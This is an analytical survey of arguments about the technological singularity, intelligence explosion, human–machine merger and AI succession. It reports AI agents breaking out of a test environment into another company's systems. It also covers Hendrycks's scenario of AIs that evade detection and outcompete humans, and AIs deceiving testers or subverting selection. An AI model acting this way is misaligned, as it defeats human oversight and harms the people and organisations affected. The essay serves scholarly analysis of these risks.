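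The third premise applies Good's reasoning to each generation in turn. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its designer by $\delta$, it should be able to design a system that exceeds it by at least $\delta$, which can design another, and so on until the series reaches AI++. This assumes what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations would bring a hundredfold increase. But if the gains halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the total increase would never exceed about 21 per cent.

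Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, but he still found the thesis plausible. He argued that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average human led Turing to design a computer, while the average human designs nothing of importance. This is only one example, and it leaves out Turing's education and colleagues.

### Whether the abilities would be used

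All three premises assume that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ during a talk. Chalmers's published paper defines the terms, but its definitions still assume a common scale of intelligence.

Chalmers framed the argument in terms of any ability that helps its possessor create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming. Such an ability could undergo a runaway increase on its own, and any abilities linked to it would rise too, but which ones are linked is an open question. Chalmers thought a link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. A runaway increase in programming ability that left political judgement unchanged would be a much less complete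 succession than the one Moravec imagined.

Chalmers took defeaters more seriously than either of these problems. He thought the most likely defeaters were motives, though disasters and shortages of resources might also intervene. People might not want to build such machines, or might actively prevent others from building them. The machines might also refuse. An AI+ system could be intelligent enough to see that creating a more intelligent successor was not in its interests, just as people worry about creating AI+. A single system that greatly valued making more intelligent systems would overcome this reluctance if it came first, but other AI+ systems might restrain it if it came later.

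### The explosion from outside and from inside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012) agreed with almost all of Chalmers's analysis and asked what anyone would observe during an intelligence explosion. He imagined a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world, with ordinary humans watching from outside.

In an inward explosion, the society keeps the same amount of matter but turns it into increasingly efficient computers. At first, the humans can record what happens and study it in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment cannot keep up, and they can measure only crude statistical properties. Even a perfect record might not help, since fully compressed information looks exactly like random noise. Hutter doubted that the humans would still associate what they saw with intelligence.

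An outward explosion is more dangerous because the society converts ever more matter into computers and outcompetes humans for resources. Humans might flee for a while, but only the speed of light limits how fast the computers could spread.

An intelligence explosion in a simulated world could take place without anyone, inside or outside, experiencing it as one. If the whole simulation speeds up uniformly, its inhabitants think faster, but everything around them also happens faster, so they notice no change unless they look out and see the external world slowing down. If the extra computing power is used to add inhabitants, no individual becomes more intelligent.

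Hutter concluded that more speed is not the same as more intelligence. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but gets less information for the amount of thinking it does. If only its surroundings speed up, it gets more information but has less time to reason about it. Either change can improve decisions, though probably only up to a point. In noughts and crosses, for example, a player who already plays perfectly cannot improve by thinking faster. Hutter's formal measure of intelligence also has a maximum, though no computer could reach it. He doubted that humans are close to the limit but could not rule it out. If they are, superhuman machines would differ from us mainly in speed and access to information, and a patient human could still understand them from a recording.

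This weakens Vinge's claim that the future would be unknowable, but it does not make people much safer. In the outward explosion, humans lose because the machines are numerous and fast, even if people can understand their thoughts.

### Competition and restraint

Vinge wrote in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the next one by law or custom only ensures that someone else gets it first. Chalmers heard the same reasoning from cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that their government would not try to prevent AI+, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

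Rivals have held back a technology before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles to two sites each, later reduced to one, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Each government had reason to fear that a large defensive system would lead the other to build more missiles, so building one had no clear advantage. Each could also check on the other by satellite. The Soviet Union signed a convention banning biological weapons, which opened for signature the same year, but then secretly expanded its weapons programme in laboratories that were much easier to hide than missile defences.

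AI is somewhere between missile defences and germ weapons in how easily it can be concealed. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a satellite picture doesn't show what model it is training. However, missile defences and germ weapons had little civilian market, whereas Vinge was writing about automation in general, which is profitable at almost every step.

In 2026 some leading AI companies slowed down. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and according to its *Path to Astra* (2026) it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

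Others called for a slower pace across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was bringing in the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

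These events are evidence against the idea that no competitor will ever accept a delay. But OpenAI stopped because its own systems had misbehaved, and its pauses did not bind anyone else. 9to5Google reported that Google announced a new frontier model within a week of the September pause. In February, Semafor had reported that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate and would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, a policy consistent with Vinge's argument. Stronger evidence against that argument would be a company that kept up its pause while a rival overtook it, or an agreement whose members could inspect one another.

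Fisher and Severini object for a different reason, arguing that belief in inevitability helps to create the race. If such machines do become inevitable, they argue, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors thought they were. The West Point discussion fits this argument well. The argument leaves governments some room to act, but less than it first seems to, because a government that changed its mind would still have to be convinced that its rivals had changed theirs.

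### Selection among machines

Competition might also affect what kind of machines succeed humans. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argued that AI systems will undergo natural selection, which requires only that individuals in a population vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems can meet these conditions without genes, since companies already use different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells.

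Hendrycks described how AIs could displace people without anyone planning it. In his scenario, a company's staff check an AI's work carefully at first. Months pass without a correction, so the company saves money by checking less. It then replaces detailed instructions with broad goals, and gives the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse lose business to those that don't. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will tend to do better and people will copy it more. Some developers may build AIs that put human interests first, but Hendrycks expected others to build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them.

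Hendrycks called the traits that selection favours "selfish", meaning that they help an AI to spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of an AI that reduces human control by helping people to develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. The definition is very broad. Hendrycks said that an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly, and by that standard any machine that replaces a worker might qualify. Selection for selfishness in this sense is plausible, but it does not show that machines will want power.

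The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, yet breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and often kill a dog that attacks people or stop it from breeding. They argue that selfishness comes from blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses which creatures reproduce. People still decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so these systems are domesticated. Boudry and Friederich do not conclude that domesticated systems are safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and armies may want lethal machines.

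Hendrycks worried largely that competition may keep AI developers from selecting for docility, as dog breeders can. Boudry and Friederich reply that selection in even a ruthless market is not blind, because participants choose what they make and buy. Whether they can avoid a trait depends largely on whether they can detect it, and an AI that deceives its testers is harder to identify than a dog that bites. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system that understood its situation would try to subvert the selection process. But they point out that the system would already have to be selfish, so this subversion cannot explain how selection made it selfish. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks's mechanism, but it does little to reduce the concern if the selfishness arose in some other way.

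Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AIs went "feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing time. Boudry still takes that possibility seriously. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he described Darwinian selection as a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures. He thought it strange that people neglect it in favour of the argument that any intelligent machine will want to survive to achieve its goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped their test environment, but they were still domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because people still decided which models to train and release. Vinge doubted that people could keep a superhuman mind confined, which suggests that this domestication might not last.

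### When the human part adds nothing

People who hold the succession view can accept that humans and machines will work closely together for a time, but they expect this to end when the human contribution no longer improves the result. Chalmers allowed that enhanced brains might start an intelligence explosion, but thought any enhancement that kept a biological core would be "at best a first stage". Biological processing is slow, and the structure of the brain may limit what it can think. Hutter similarly argued that in a brain with technological additions, only the additions could keep growing, until the biological part became superfluous.

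Hendrycks applied the same reasoning to groups. He thought AIs might at first have reason to keep humans involved, because varied groups often make better decisions than a single expert, but not once AIs were superior in every cognitive respect. A jury may well be more accurate than one expert, he wrote, but not if it consists of adults and toddlers.

The comparison works if a jury's only purpose is accuracy. Defendants also have a right to be judged by their fellow citizens, and would keep it even if a panel of professors reached the correct verdict more often. People might likewise keep a role in decisions because those decisions affect their lives, even if their involvement makes the decisions worse. Licklider gave humans the job of setting goals, and a machine can be better at reaching a goal without having any right to choose it. Machines would fully succeed humans only if people lost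 that job too. In Hendrycks's story, people start handing it to machines to save on supervision, well before any machine is more intelligent than they are.

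## The view that humans and machines will merge

On this view, greater-than-human intelligence will come from people and machines that work together so closely that they amount to one mind. This change in their relationship leads to the singularity. Vinge thought a separate machine could also produce a singularity, but he devoted a section of his 1993 paper to the merger, which he called intelligence amplification (IA).

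### Vinge's case for amplifying people

Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) would be easier than building an artificial mind because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans. Anyone starting from nothing would have to work out what people really are and then reproduce all of it in a machine, whereas IA could add to a person without rebuilding what was already there.

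Vinge offered two precedents from biology, which he called conjectural. The biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism, in which different organisms benefit each other, is a great driving force in evolution. Cairns-Smith had proposed that life began as an adjunct to crystals, an idea Moravec had used to argue that machines would replace us. The second precedent fits a merger poorly, because in Cairns-Smith's account life eventually replaced the crystals.

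Vinge thought that most people developing intelligence amplification (IA) did not recognise it as such. He counted every improvement in people's ability to find or share information as, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. That standard is broad enough to include a library catalogue. His list of research projects shows more clearly that he wanted people and programs to think through problems together.

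Vinge proposed displays and controls that would let people use their intuition to help steer "hill-climbing" programs, which search for the best solution through a series of small improvements. Artists would combine their own abilities with the computer's instead of using it only to save labour. He thought decision support systems were too much like oracles, and wanted users to guide the program as well as receive its advice. He also suggested chess tournaments for human–computer teams and research on direct links between computers and nerves.

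Vinge suggested treating a group of people on a shared network as a "combination organism". Software could help the group keep to the subject and use each member's expertise without dealing with that member's ego. He said this would suit teams better than politics, where the software would only enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

One of Vinge's proposed projects was to develop interfaces that let people use computers and networks without sitting in front of a machine. It has succeeded completely, and billions of people now carry a smartphone. A person with a phone can look up almost any published fact but has not surpassed the best human minds across intellectual work, so easier access to information is evidently not enough to produce superhuman intelligence.

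The argument that IA is easier is also weaker now. Developers built today's leading AI systems without first working out what people are, which Vinge had expected to be necessary, and training gave the systems many abilities that nobody knew how to program. Extending a person might still turn out to be easier than building a capable machine.

Vinge had hoped to find that intelligence amplification (IA) was clearly safer than AI, but admitted that he had not. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution make people see competition "in a deadly light", so a machine designed from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human.

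In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) credited a version of this second worry to his friend Mike Gannis, who said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge agreed with everything except the choice of Gannis. To reduce the danger, he suggested that governments and others strongly encourage public research on IA, since nobody could ban secret military research on it. He also suggested that as many people as possible should benefit from it, because he considered humanity as a whole already a greater-than-human source of wisdom.

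Vinge still saw an advantage in intelligence amplification (IA). It might help researchers keep up as events approached the runaway, and although this might not slow anything down, somebody would at least be thinking about the matter. In his 2010 notes, he wrote that extreme IA would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, but that it could also come gradually.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

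The American inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to popularise the idea that humans and machines will merge. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its effects so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. His definition is about the pace of change, and superhuman intelligence matters mainly because it keeps that pace increasing after unaided people can no longer follow.

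Kurzweil derived that pace from what he called the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that any method of solving a problem follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, and then leveling off as it approaches its limits. By then a different method is ready to take over. The S-curves join up, so the technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

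As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed for a given price kept growing through all four changes of technology, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001.

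Kurzweil explained this with a feedback loop. Let $V$ be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and $W$ the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

$$V = aW, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = bV$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $dW/dt = abW$, so knowledge and power both grow exponentially. He then added that total spending on computing, $N$, grows exponentially too, and that knowledge grows in proportion to $N$ times $V$. If $N = e^{rt}$, the solution is

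$$W = W_0 \exp\left(\frac{ab}{r}\left(e^{rt} - 1\right)\right)$$

This is a double exponential, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially. It follows from Kurzweil's assumptions, although an error in his derivation led him to print a formula with $t^2$ in the exponent, which grows more slowly. A double exponential is still finite at every date, and Kurzweil agreed that growth would never become infinite.

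The assumptions are the weaker part, because spending cannot outgrow the economy for ever and power may not stay proportional to knowledge as the easy improvements run out. Vinge's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, in which software improves only with the logarithm of hardware, shows how much the result depends on the choice of formula.

In the essay, Kurzweil estimated that a brain performs $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations a second and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. Nvidia's best consumer graphics card that year cost about $1,600 and could perform roughly $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ low-precision operations a second, so $1,000 bought about a twenty-fourth of Kurzweil's figure. If computing power for a given price doubled every year, as he assumed, the prediction would be less than five years late, though a slower rate would make it later. That is quite good for a forecast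 made 22 years ahead, but it concerns only hardware, and nobody knows whether his estimate for the brain is right.

### Six epochs and two dates

Kurzweil thought the law applied to evolution as a whole, which he divided into six epochs. Each epoch uses the previous one's ways of handling information to produce the next. Over the first four, information is stored in the structure of atoms, then DNA, then brains, then technology. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with technology, and the singularity begins. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises the matter and energy of the universe for computation.

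He supported this history with a chart of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, in which the gaps between events shrink steadily towards the present. To show that the pattern did not depend on his own choices, he combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and found the same trend. But everyone who compiled those lists lived in recent times. People know recent history in much finer detail, so they tend to pick milestones closer together as they approach their own time, and a scholar in 1800 might well have found history accelerating towards 1800.

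Kurzweil expects AI to match humans in 2029 and the singularity to arrive in 2045. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept both dates, according to *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (Losey, 2024). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created. Penguin's summary, *The Singularity is Nearer*, gives the figure as a millionfold. It is hard to know what would make either figure correct, because there is no unit for measuring intelligence on such a scale.

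Reviewers of the 2024 book also differ on whether the fifth epoch has begun. *At the cusp of a new epoch* (Blog of the APA, 2024) places us in it already, while according to a Cato Institute review, Kurzweil expects it by the end of the decade. The epochs are defined so broadly that a few brain implants could count as either the start of a merger or a minor medical technology.

In 2005, Kurzweil expected billions of nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, to enter the brain through its capillaries and work alongside its neurons. By 2024, he was describing brain–computer interfaces that would extend the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, with layers of virtual neurons running on remote computers. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects people to build these interfaces "aided by superhuman AI".

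That phrase is a problem for the view that the merger will lead to the singularity. In Penguin's summary, AI exceeds human intelligence by the end of this decade and becomes superintelligent during the 2030s, before people connect their brains to it. If that AI started to drive events, the singularity in Vinge's sense would already have happened, and the merger would be a way for people to catch up. Vinge's IA fits the view better, because there the close relationship between humans and machines produces the first superhuman mind.

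### A singularity that people can follow

Vinge's singularity is a horizon that nobody living before it can see past. Kurzweil placed the horizon in a similar position but thought it would move as people approached. In his view, growth rates would look "essentially vertical" only to unenhanced humans, while people who merged with their technology would become intelligent enough to keep up. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium to them, and they would spend part of it making themselves still more intelligent.

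Vinge saw the appeal of this view, writing in 2010 that the singularity might be as easy to navigate as past technological revolutions for people who were themselves becoming smarter. But he concluded in the same notes that people today still know no more about the world after the singularity, because its most intelligent participants would be beyond us.

These positions are compatible, since Vinge was talking about what people can know beforehand and Kurzweil mostly about what participants will understand at the time. An enhanced person in 2045 might find the world intelligible, but that wouldn't help anyone trying to predict it in 2026. Kurzweil also claimed that present-day humans have enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about life after the singularity. That is plausible for very general statements, but it is a weak basis for more specific ones, such as his claim that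 the new intelligence will revere its biological ancestors.

Kurzweil's promise of participation also covers only people who are willing and able to merge. He wrote that superhuman intelligences would appear to everyone else as devoted servants, and that serving these people would take up only a trivial part of the machines' capacity. For those who do not merge, this is close to the succession view, except that the successors are kind to them.

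### Minds made of many people and machines

Humans and machines could also merge on the scale of all humanity, rather than inside individual people's heads. Stock calls such a merger Metaman in his 1993 book of that name, which Vinge listed under the path on which the internet itself becomes alive and intelligent.

Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, has a similar idea, which he calls the global brain. In the 1990s he and Johan Bollen proposed making the web learn from its users, roughly as a brain does. A link would become stronger whenever people followed it. If many people went from one page to a second and then to a third, the web would create a direct link from the first to the third. Visitors would improve the network's organisation just by looking for what they wanted.

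In a 2012 reply to Chalmers, Heylighen argued that superhuman intelligence can emerge only in such a network. He thought intelligence depends on constant, detailed interaction with the world through senses and action, so it could not take off inside an isolated computer. This is a reasonable objection to the idea of an AI that improves itself by thought alone. It is a weaker argument that people must be part of the system, because machines can have their own cameras, robots and laboratories.

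*A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) explains how such a system might become more intelligent without a sudden break. Better models of the environment help people to change it, and the changed environment creates problems that require better models. Farming, for example, gave people a more reliable food supply and larger settlements, which needed storage, building, waste management and ways to trade with strangers. Veitas and Weinbaum call this process "intelligence expansion", which covers both slow growth and explosions, and trace it back about 2.5 million years to the first toolmakers. They warn that the environment may now be changing faster than people can model it, which leads to dangerous policies. They also hold that a society is shaped much more by the interactions among its members than by the nature of those members. If so, a society could go on developing as more and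 more of its members were machines, though not necessarily in ways that were good for the humans in it.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who belong to a research team at Google, update this idea in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They think the usual picture of the singularity, a single giant mind improving itself, is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". In their view, earlier intelligence explosions came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than anyone's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how the accounts fitted into the wider economy, so the system was in practice more intelligent than he was.

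They find the same pattern inside AI models. In an earlier study, members of the group examined DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and other reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The models' written reasoning contained something like a debate, with questions and checks from different perspectives. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, the models became more accurate on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to debate, and rewarding a model only for correct answers made the behaviour more common.

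Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to involve "centaurs", combinations of humans and AI agents. These might be one person directing many agents, one AI serving many people, or shifting groups of both. Agents can already copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results. To govern these combinations, they recommend institutions in which AI systems and people hold defined roles and check one another, much as a court can function regardless of who the judge is.

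The experiments on reasoning models support the claim that argument improves thinking, but each debate took place inside one machine, so they do not show that people have to take part. The history does not show this either. Earlier gains may have come from social organisation because nobody could enlarge an individual human brain, but engineers can enlarge an artificial one. The paper's statement that "humans remain in the loop" is better read as a recommendation than as a finding. The paper predicts that eight billion people will eventually interact with trillions of agents, and even one trillion would be 125 for each person.

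Some of its examples are also weak evidence. It cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, as an early glimpse of a society of interacting minds. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of what agents write on such platforms, calls Moltbook "a uniquely messy corpus". The study also discusses a philosophical paper on another site whose contributors might have been one agent, that agent's subagents or people pretending to be agents.

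Evans and colleagues conclude that the intelligence explosion "is already here". But if a bureaucracy counts as a greater intelligence than its members, greater-than-human intelligence has been driving events since Sumer. To call the present a singularity in Vinge's sense, they would have to show that centaurs are superhuman in some way that earlier institutions were not.

### When a tool becomes part of a mind

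All these versions count a person and a machine as one thinker. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for doing so in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They compared two people on their way to a museum. Inga remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. They held that if we would call a process part of someone's thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it that when it happens outside.

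They did not think this was true of every tool. Otto always carries his notebook, gets information from it easily, believes what he reads in it without checking, and wrote the information there because he had accepted it. A book in a distant library meets none of these conditions.

Clark's later work helps explain how a brain could come to use outside resources so fluently. In *Extending the Predictive Mind* (2022), Clark suggests that the brain chooses actions by predicting their results. On this account, a brain can treat looking something up and trying to remember it as alternative actions, and pick whichever it predicts will work better. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that building "hybrid thinking systems" is part of human nature, and that recognising this should change how we think about the threats and promises of AI.

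The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being connected to a process does not make something part of it. Otto's notebook may affect his thinking without doing any thinking itself. This objection is weaker against generative AI, which does much more than store sentences. But generative AI fits Clark and Chalmers's conditions worse than the notebook does. Otto had already accepted what he wrote down, while a chatbot produces statements that its user has never considered and would often be unwise to trust without checking.

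*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes the category of "midtended cognition" for such cases. It places work with generative AI between intended creation, which a person directs from within, and extended cognition, in which outside processes become part of the person's own thinking. For example, someone who accepts half of a suggested paragraph and rewrites the rest is doing something between composing the text and looking it up.

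Under the extended mind thesis, a person with a very good AI system could count as a single superhuman thinker, as Vinge's third route requires. Whether the person and the AI together would do better than the AI alone is an empirical question, and calling the AI part of the person's mind does not answer it.

### Whether the human becomes a passenger

Chalmers and Hutter thought that the biological part of a merged mind would eventually hold the system back or become superfluous. This is one of the main objections to Kurzweil's view, and his own figures support it. He expected the machine part to double in power at least every year while the biological part stayed the same. If the machine part began with a thousandth of the biological part's power, the two would be about equal after ten years, and the machine part would be about a thousand times more powerful after twenty. Kurzweil accepted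 that the machine part would "ultimately predominate".

One reply is that computing power and control are different. A ship's captain decides where the ship goes but contributes almost nothing to the force that moves it. Vinge paraphrased a suggestion by David Brin, another science fiction writer, that the computer could become a kind of extra neocortex, while the organic part kept wanting things and setting goals, as humans have always been good at doing.

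Brin's arrangement works only if the human part can understand what it is choosing, and that gets harder as the gap between the two parts grows. If the machine part finds the options, predicts their results and describes them to the human part, the human might approve every decision without really making any. People can already accept a route from a navigation system without knowing the alternatives. Vinge also had doubts about how long the human part would matter, remarking that in this context "biological life doesn't have legs".

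Kurzweil's other reply is that the machine part would be human too. It would derive from human designs and belong to the same civilisation, so future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". This answers the objection mostly by changing what "human" means. Moravec could have said the same of his mind children, which would also inherit human culture, but he described them as replacing us.

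Kurzweil's book presents objections to his view in an imaginary conversation between several characters, including himself, Molly, a woman from 2004, and George, a machine intelligence from 2048. George promises that he will always be devoted to Molly, and she answers that she will be his "revered pet". She also worries that if she stays biological, she will be using matter and energy that could support many faster minds. Kurzweil replies that preserving the biosphere would take few resources, since it contains less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, and that people try to preserve the rainforest today. Molly responds that there is still a little of it left. By Kurzweil's arithmetic, preserving people would take few resources, but that doesn't guarantee they would be preserved, because people destroy many things that would take little to keep.

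### Whether the same person comes out

Even if the merged being stays in control, it might not be the person who began the process. Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist", someone who considers patterns of information to be the fundamental reality. He says the particles in his brain and body change within weeks while the pattern continues, so he survives as long as the pattern does. He exaggerates the turnover, since the DNA in most neurons of the adult cortex keeps its original atoms for life. But his argument depends only on the idea that a person can survive a change of material.

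The usual objection to this view is that a pattern can be copied. If a machine recorded someone's pattern and built a duplicate while the original was still alive, there would be two people with the same pattern and different futures. They could not both be the original, so having the right pattern cannot be enough to make someone the same person. A gradual merger avoids this problem because at every stage only one person could be the original.

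In a 2010 paper, Chalmers imagined replacing 1 per cent of a person's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. It is hard to believe that the person dies in any particular month, and after 100 months no biological brain is left. He concluded that gradual replacement would probably preserve the person.

However, that argument assumes that the new parts do the same job as the old ones, so that the person ends up with the same memories, abilities and character. In a merger, the new parts are supposed to do much more, and many small changes can add up to a very large one. Someone who keeps their memories but becomes a million times more intelligent may have survived in the way a village survives when it grows into a city.

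Vinge saw a problem even in the best future he could imagine, in which humans become their own successors. He thought a mind that stayed the same size could not live indefinitely, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. It would have to grow, and he asked what "fellow-feeling" it could have, once it had grown enough, with the mind it had once been. The later mind would be everything the original had been, and vastly more.

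The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is not identity but the psychological connection between earlier and later selves, such as memories, intentions and traits of character. This connection comes in degrees. Most eighty-year-olds have only weak connections with themselves at eight, yet few people regard growing up as a kind of death. By that standard, a slow merger with machines could be as good as ordinary life if the person at each stage remembered and endorsed the stage before. A sudden merger might be little better than being replaced by a stranger with one's memories.

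Parfit's answer is less helpful for the collective versions, because it may be unclear whose survival is in question. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and speculated that the boundary between self and others might come to depend on the bandwidth between them. A person who joined such a mind could keep all their memories but share them with a million others.

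## The view that the relationship changes without a singularity

Moravec and Kurzweil both expected some mind, either artificial or a merger of human and machine, to surpass present-day humans. Other writers think machines can keep changing human life indefinitely without this happening, but they disagree about whether that would be good. Some expect people to stay in control of AI, much as they have with electricity. Others fear that people could gradually lose control of their societies without any single machine outsmarting them.

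### Walsh's case against a runaway

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh described the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself to become more intelligent, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and soon exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He thought this improbable, but he didn't doubt that machines would surpass people, and he expected them to do so in 30 or 40 years. He thought we might have to program much of this superhuman AI "painfully ourselves".

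Walsh therefore disagrees with Good and Kurzweil more than with Vinge, whose definition does not require runaway growth in machine intelligence. Even if all of Walsh's arguments are correct, a singularity in Vinge's sense could still happen.

Walsh first noted that whether machine intelligence appears to explode depends on how it is measured. If a machine's score doubles with each generation, from 100 to 200 to 400, the logarithm of the score rises by the same amount each time. A researcher who used the logarithm as the measure would therefore report steady growth and no explosion. Nobody has a scale that settles which description is right, and Walsh simply assumed that a reasonable one exists.

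Walsh's first argument, which he named after a fast-thinking dog, is that faster chips will not produce intelligence by themselves. Vinge had imagined speeding up a dog's mind to distinguish weak from strong superhumanity. Walsh used the same example to argue that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also takes years of experience and training, and he doubted that a higher clock speed could replace them.

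Vinge never thought speed was enough, so Walsh's dog argument counts only against people who assume that faster chips lead directly to smarter minds. The argument is also a little weaker than when Walsh wrote that intelligence is much more than thinking "faster or longer", because today's reasoning models often solve harder problems when they have longer to work on them. The extra time seems to help because the models have already learned in training how to use it, and a dog has had no equivalent training.

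Walsh also disputed the idea that human-level intelligence is a tipping point. He described it as one part of a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and asked whether a machine would have to surpass the average human or the smartest one ever. A reasonable reply is that human level matters because humans currently design AI, so the relevant level is whatever that job requires. But this reply does not address Walsh's further point that anyone who assumes people can build a machine good enough to start runaway improvement has already assumed much of the conclusion.

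One of the arguments Walsh considered strongest is that being good at a task is different from being able to improve at it. Chalmers had thought that if people created AI by machine learning, they would probably soon improve the learning algorithm and get something more intelligent. Walsh saw no reason to expect this. By 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision, mainly through more data and larger networks, but a system that recognised speech better was no better at designing learning algorithms. Humans also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning in general.

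Recent results have weakened this argument more than any of Walsh's others. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. Language models can learn to program well, and programming is a large part of AI research, so being good at tasks and being able to improve AI are less separate than they were in 2016. The improvements might still get smaller each time, as Walsh also argued.

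He also pointed out that complex systems often have limits that nobody designed, such as Dunbar's number, which limits human social groups to between 100 and 250 stable relationships. He saw no reason to think that human intelligence is close to its limit, but little reason to think that the limit is far above us.

The theory of computation gives more definite limits. If a problem of size $n$ takes $2^n$ steps to solve, a computer a thousand times faster can handle problems only about ten units larger, because $2^{10} = 1024$. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, however fast the computer. Walsh acknowledged that much of this theory is about the worst case, while AI often uses shortcuts that work well enough in practice. No result of 2026 affects these limits, but they apply to human minds as well, so a machine bound by them could still be far more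 capable than any person.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more interested in what happens when people use intelligent machines than in how intelligent the machines can become. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they restated their thesis that a long chain of causes connects a new capability to its effects on society, and that the benefits and harms appear when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.

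Narayanan and Kapoor divide this chain into four stages. Developers improve the capabilities of models, companies build products around them, users learn what to do with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. The last can be extremely slow, and their example is air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the enormous cost of not modernising. Even learning to use a product can take a while. Almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, less than 1 per cent of its users tried them on any given day.

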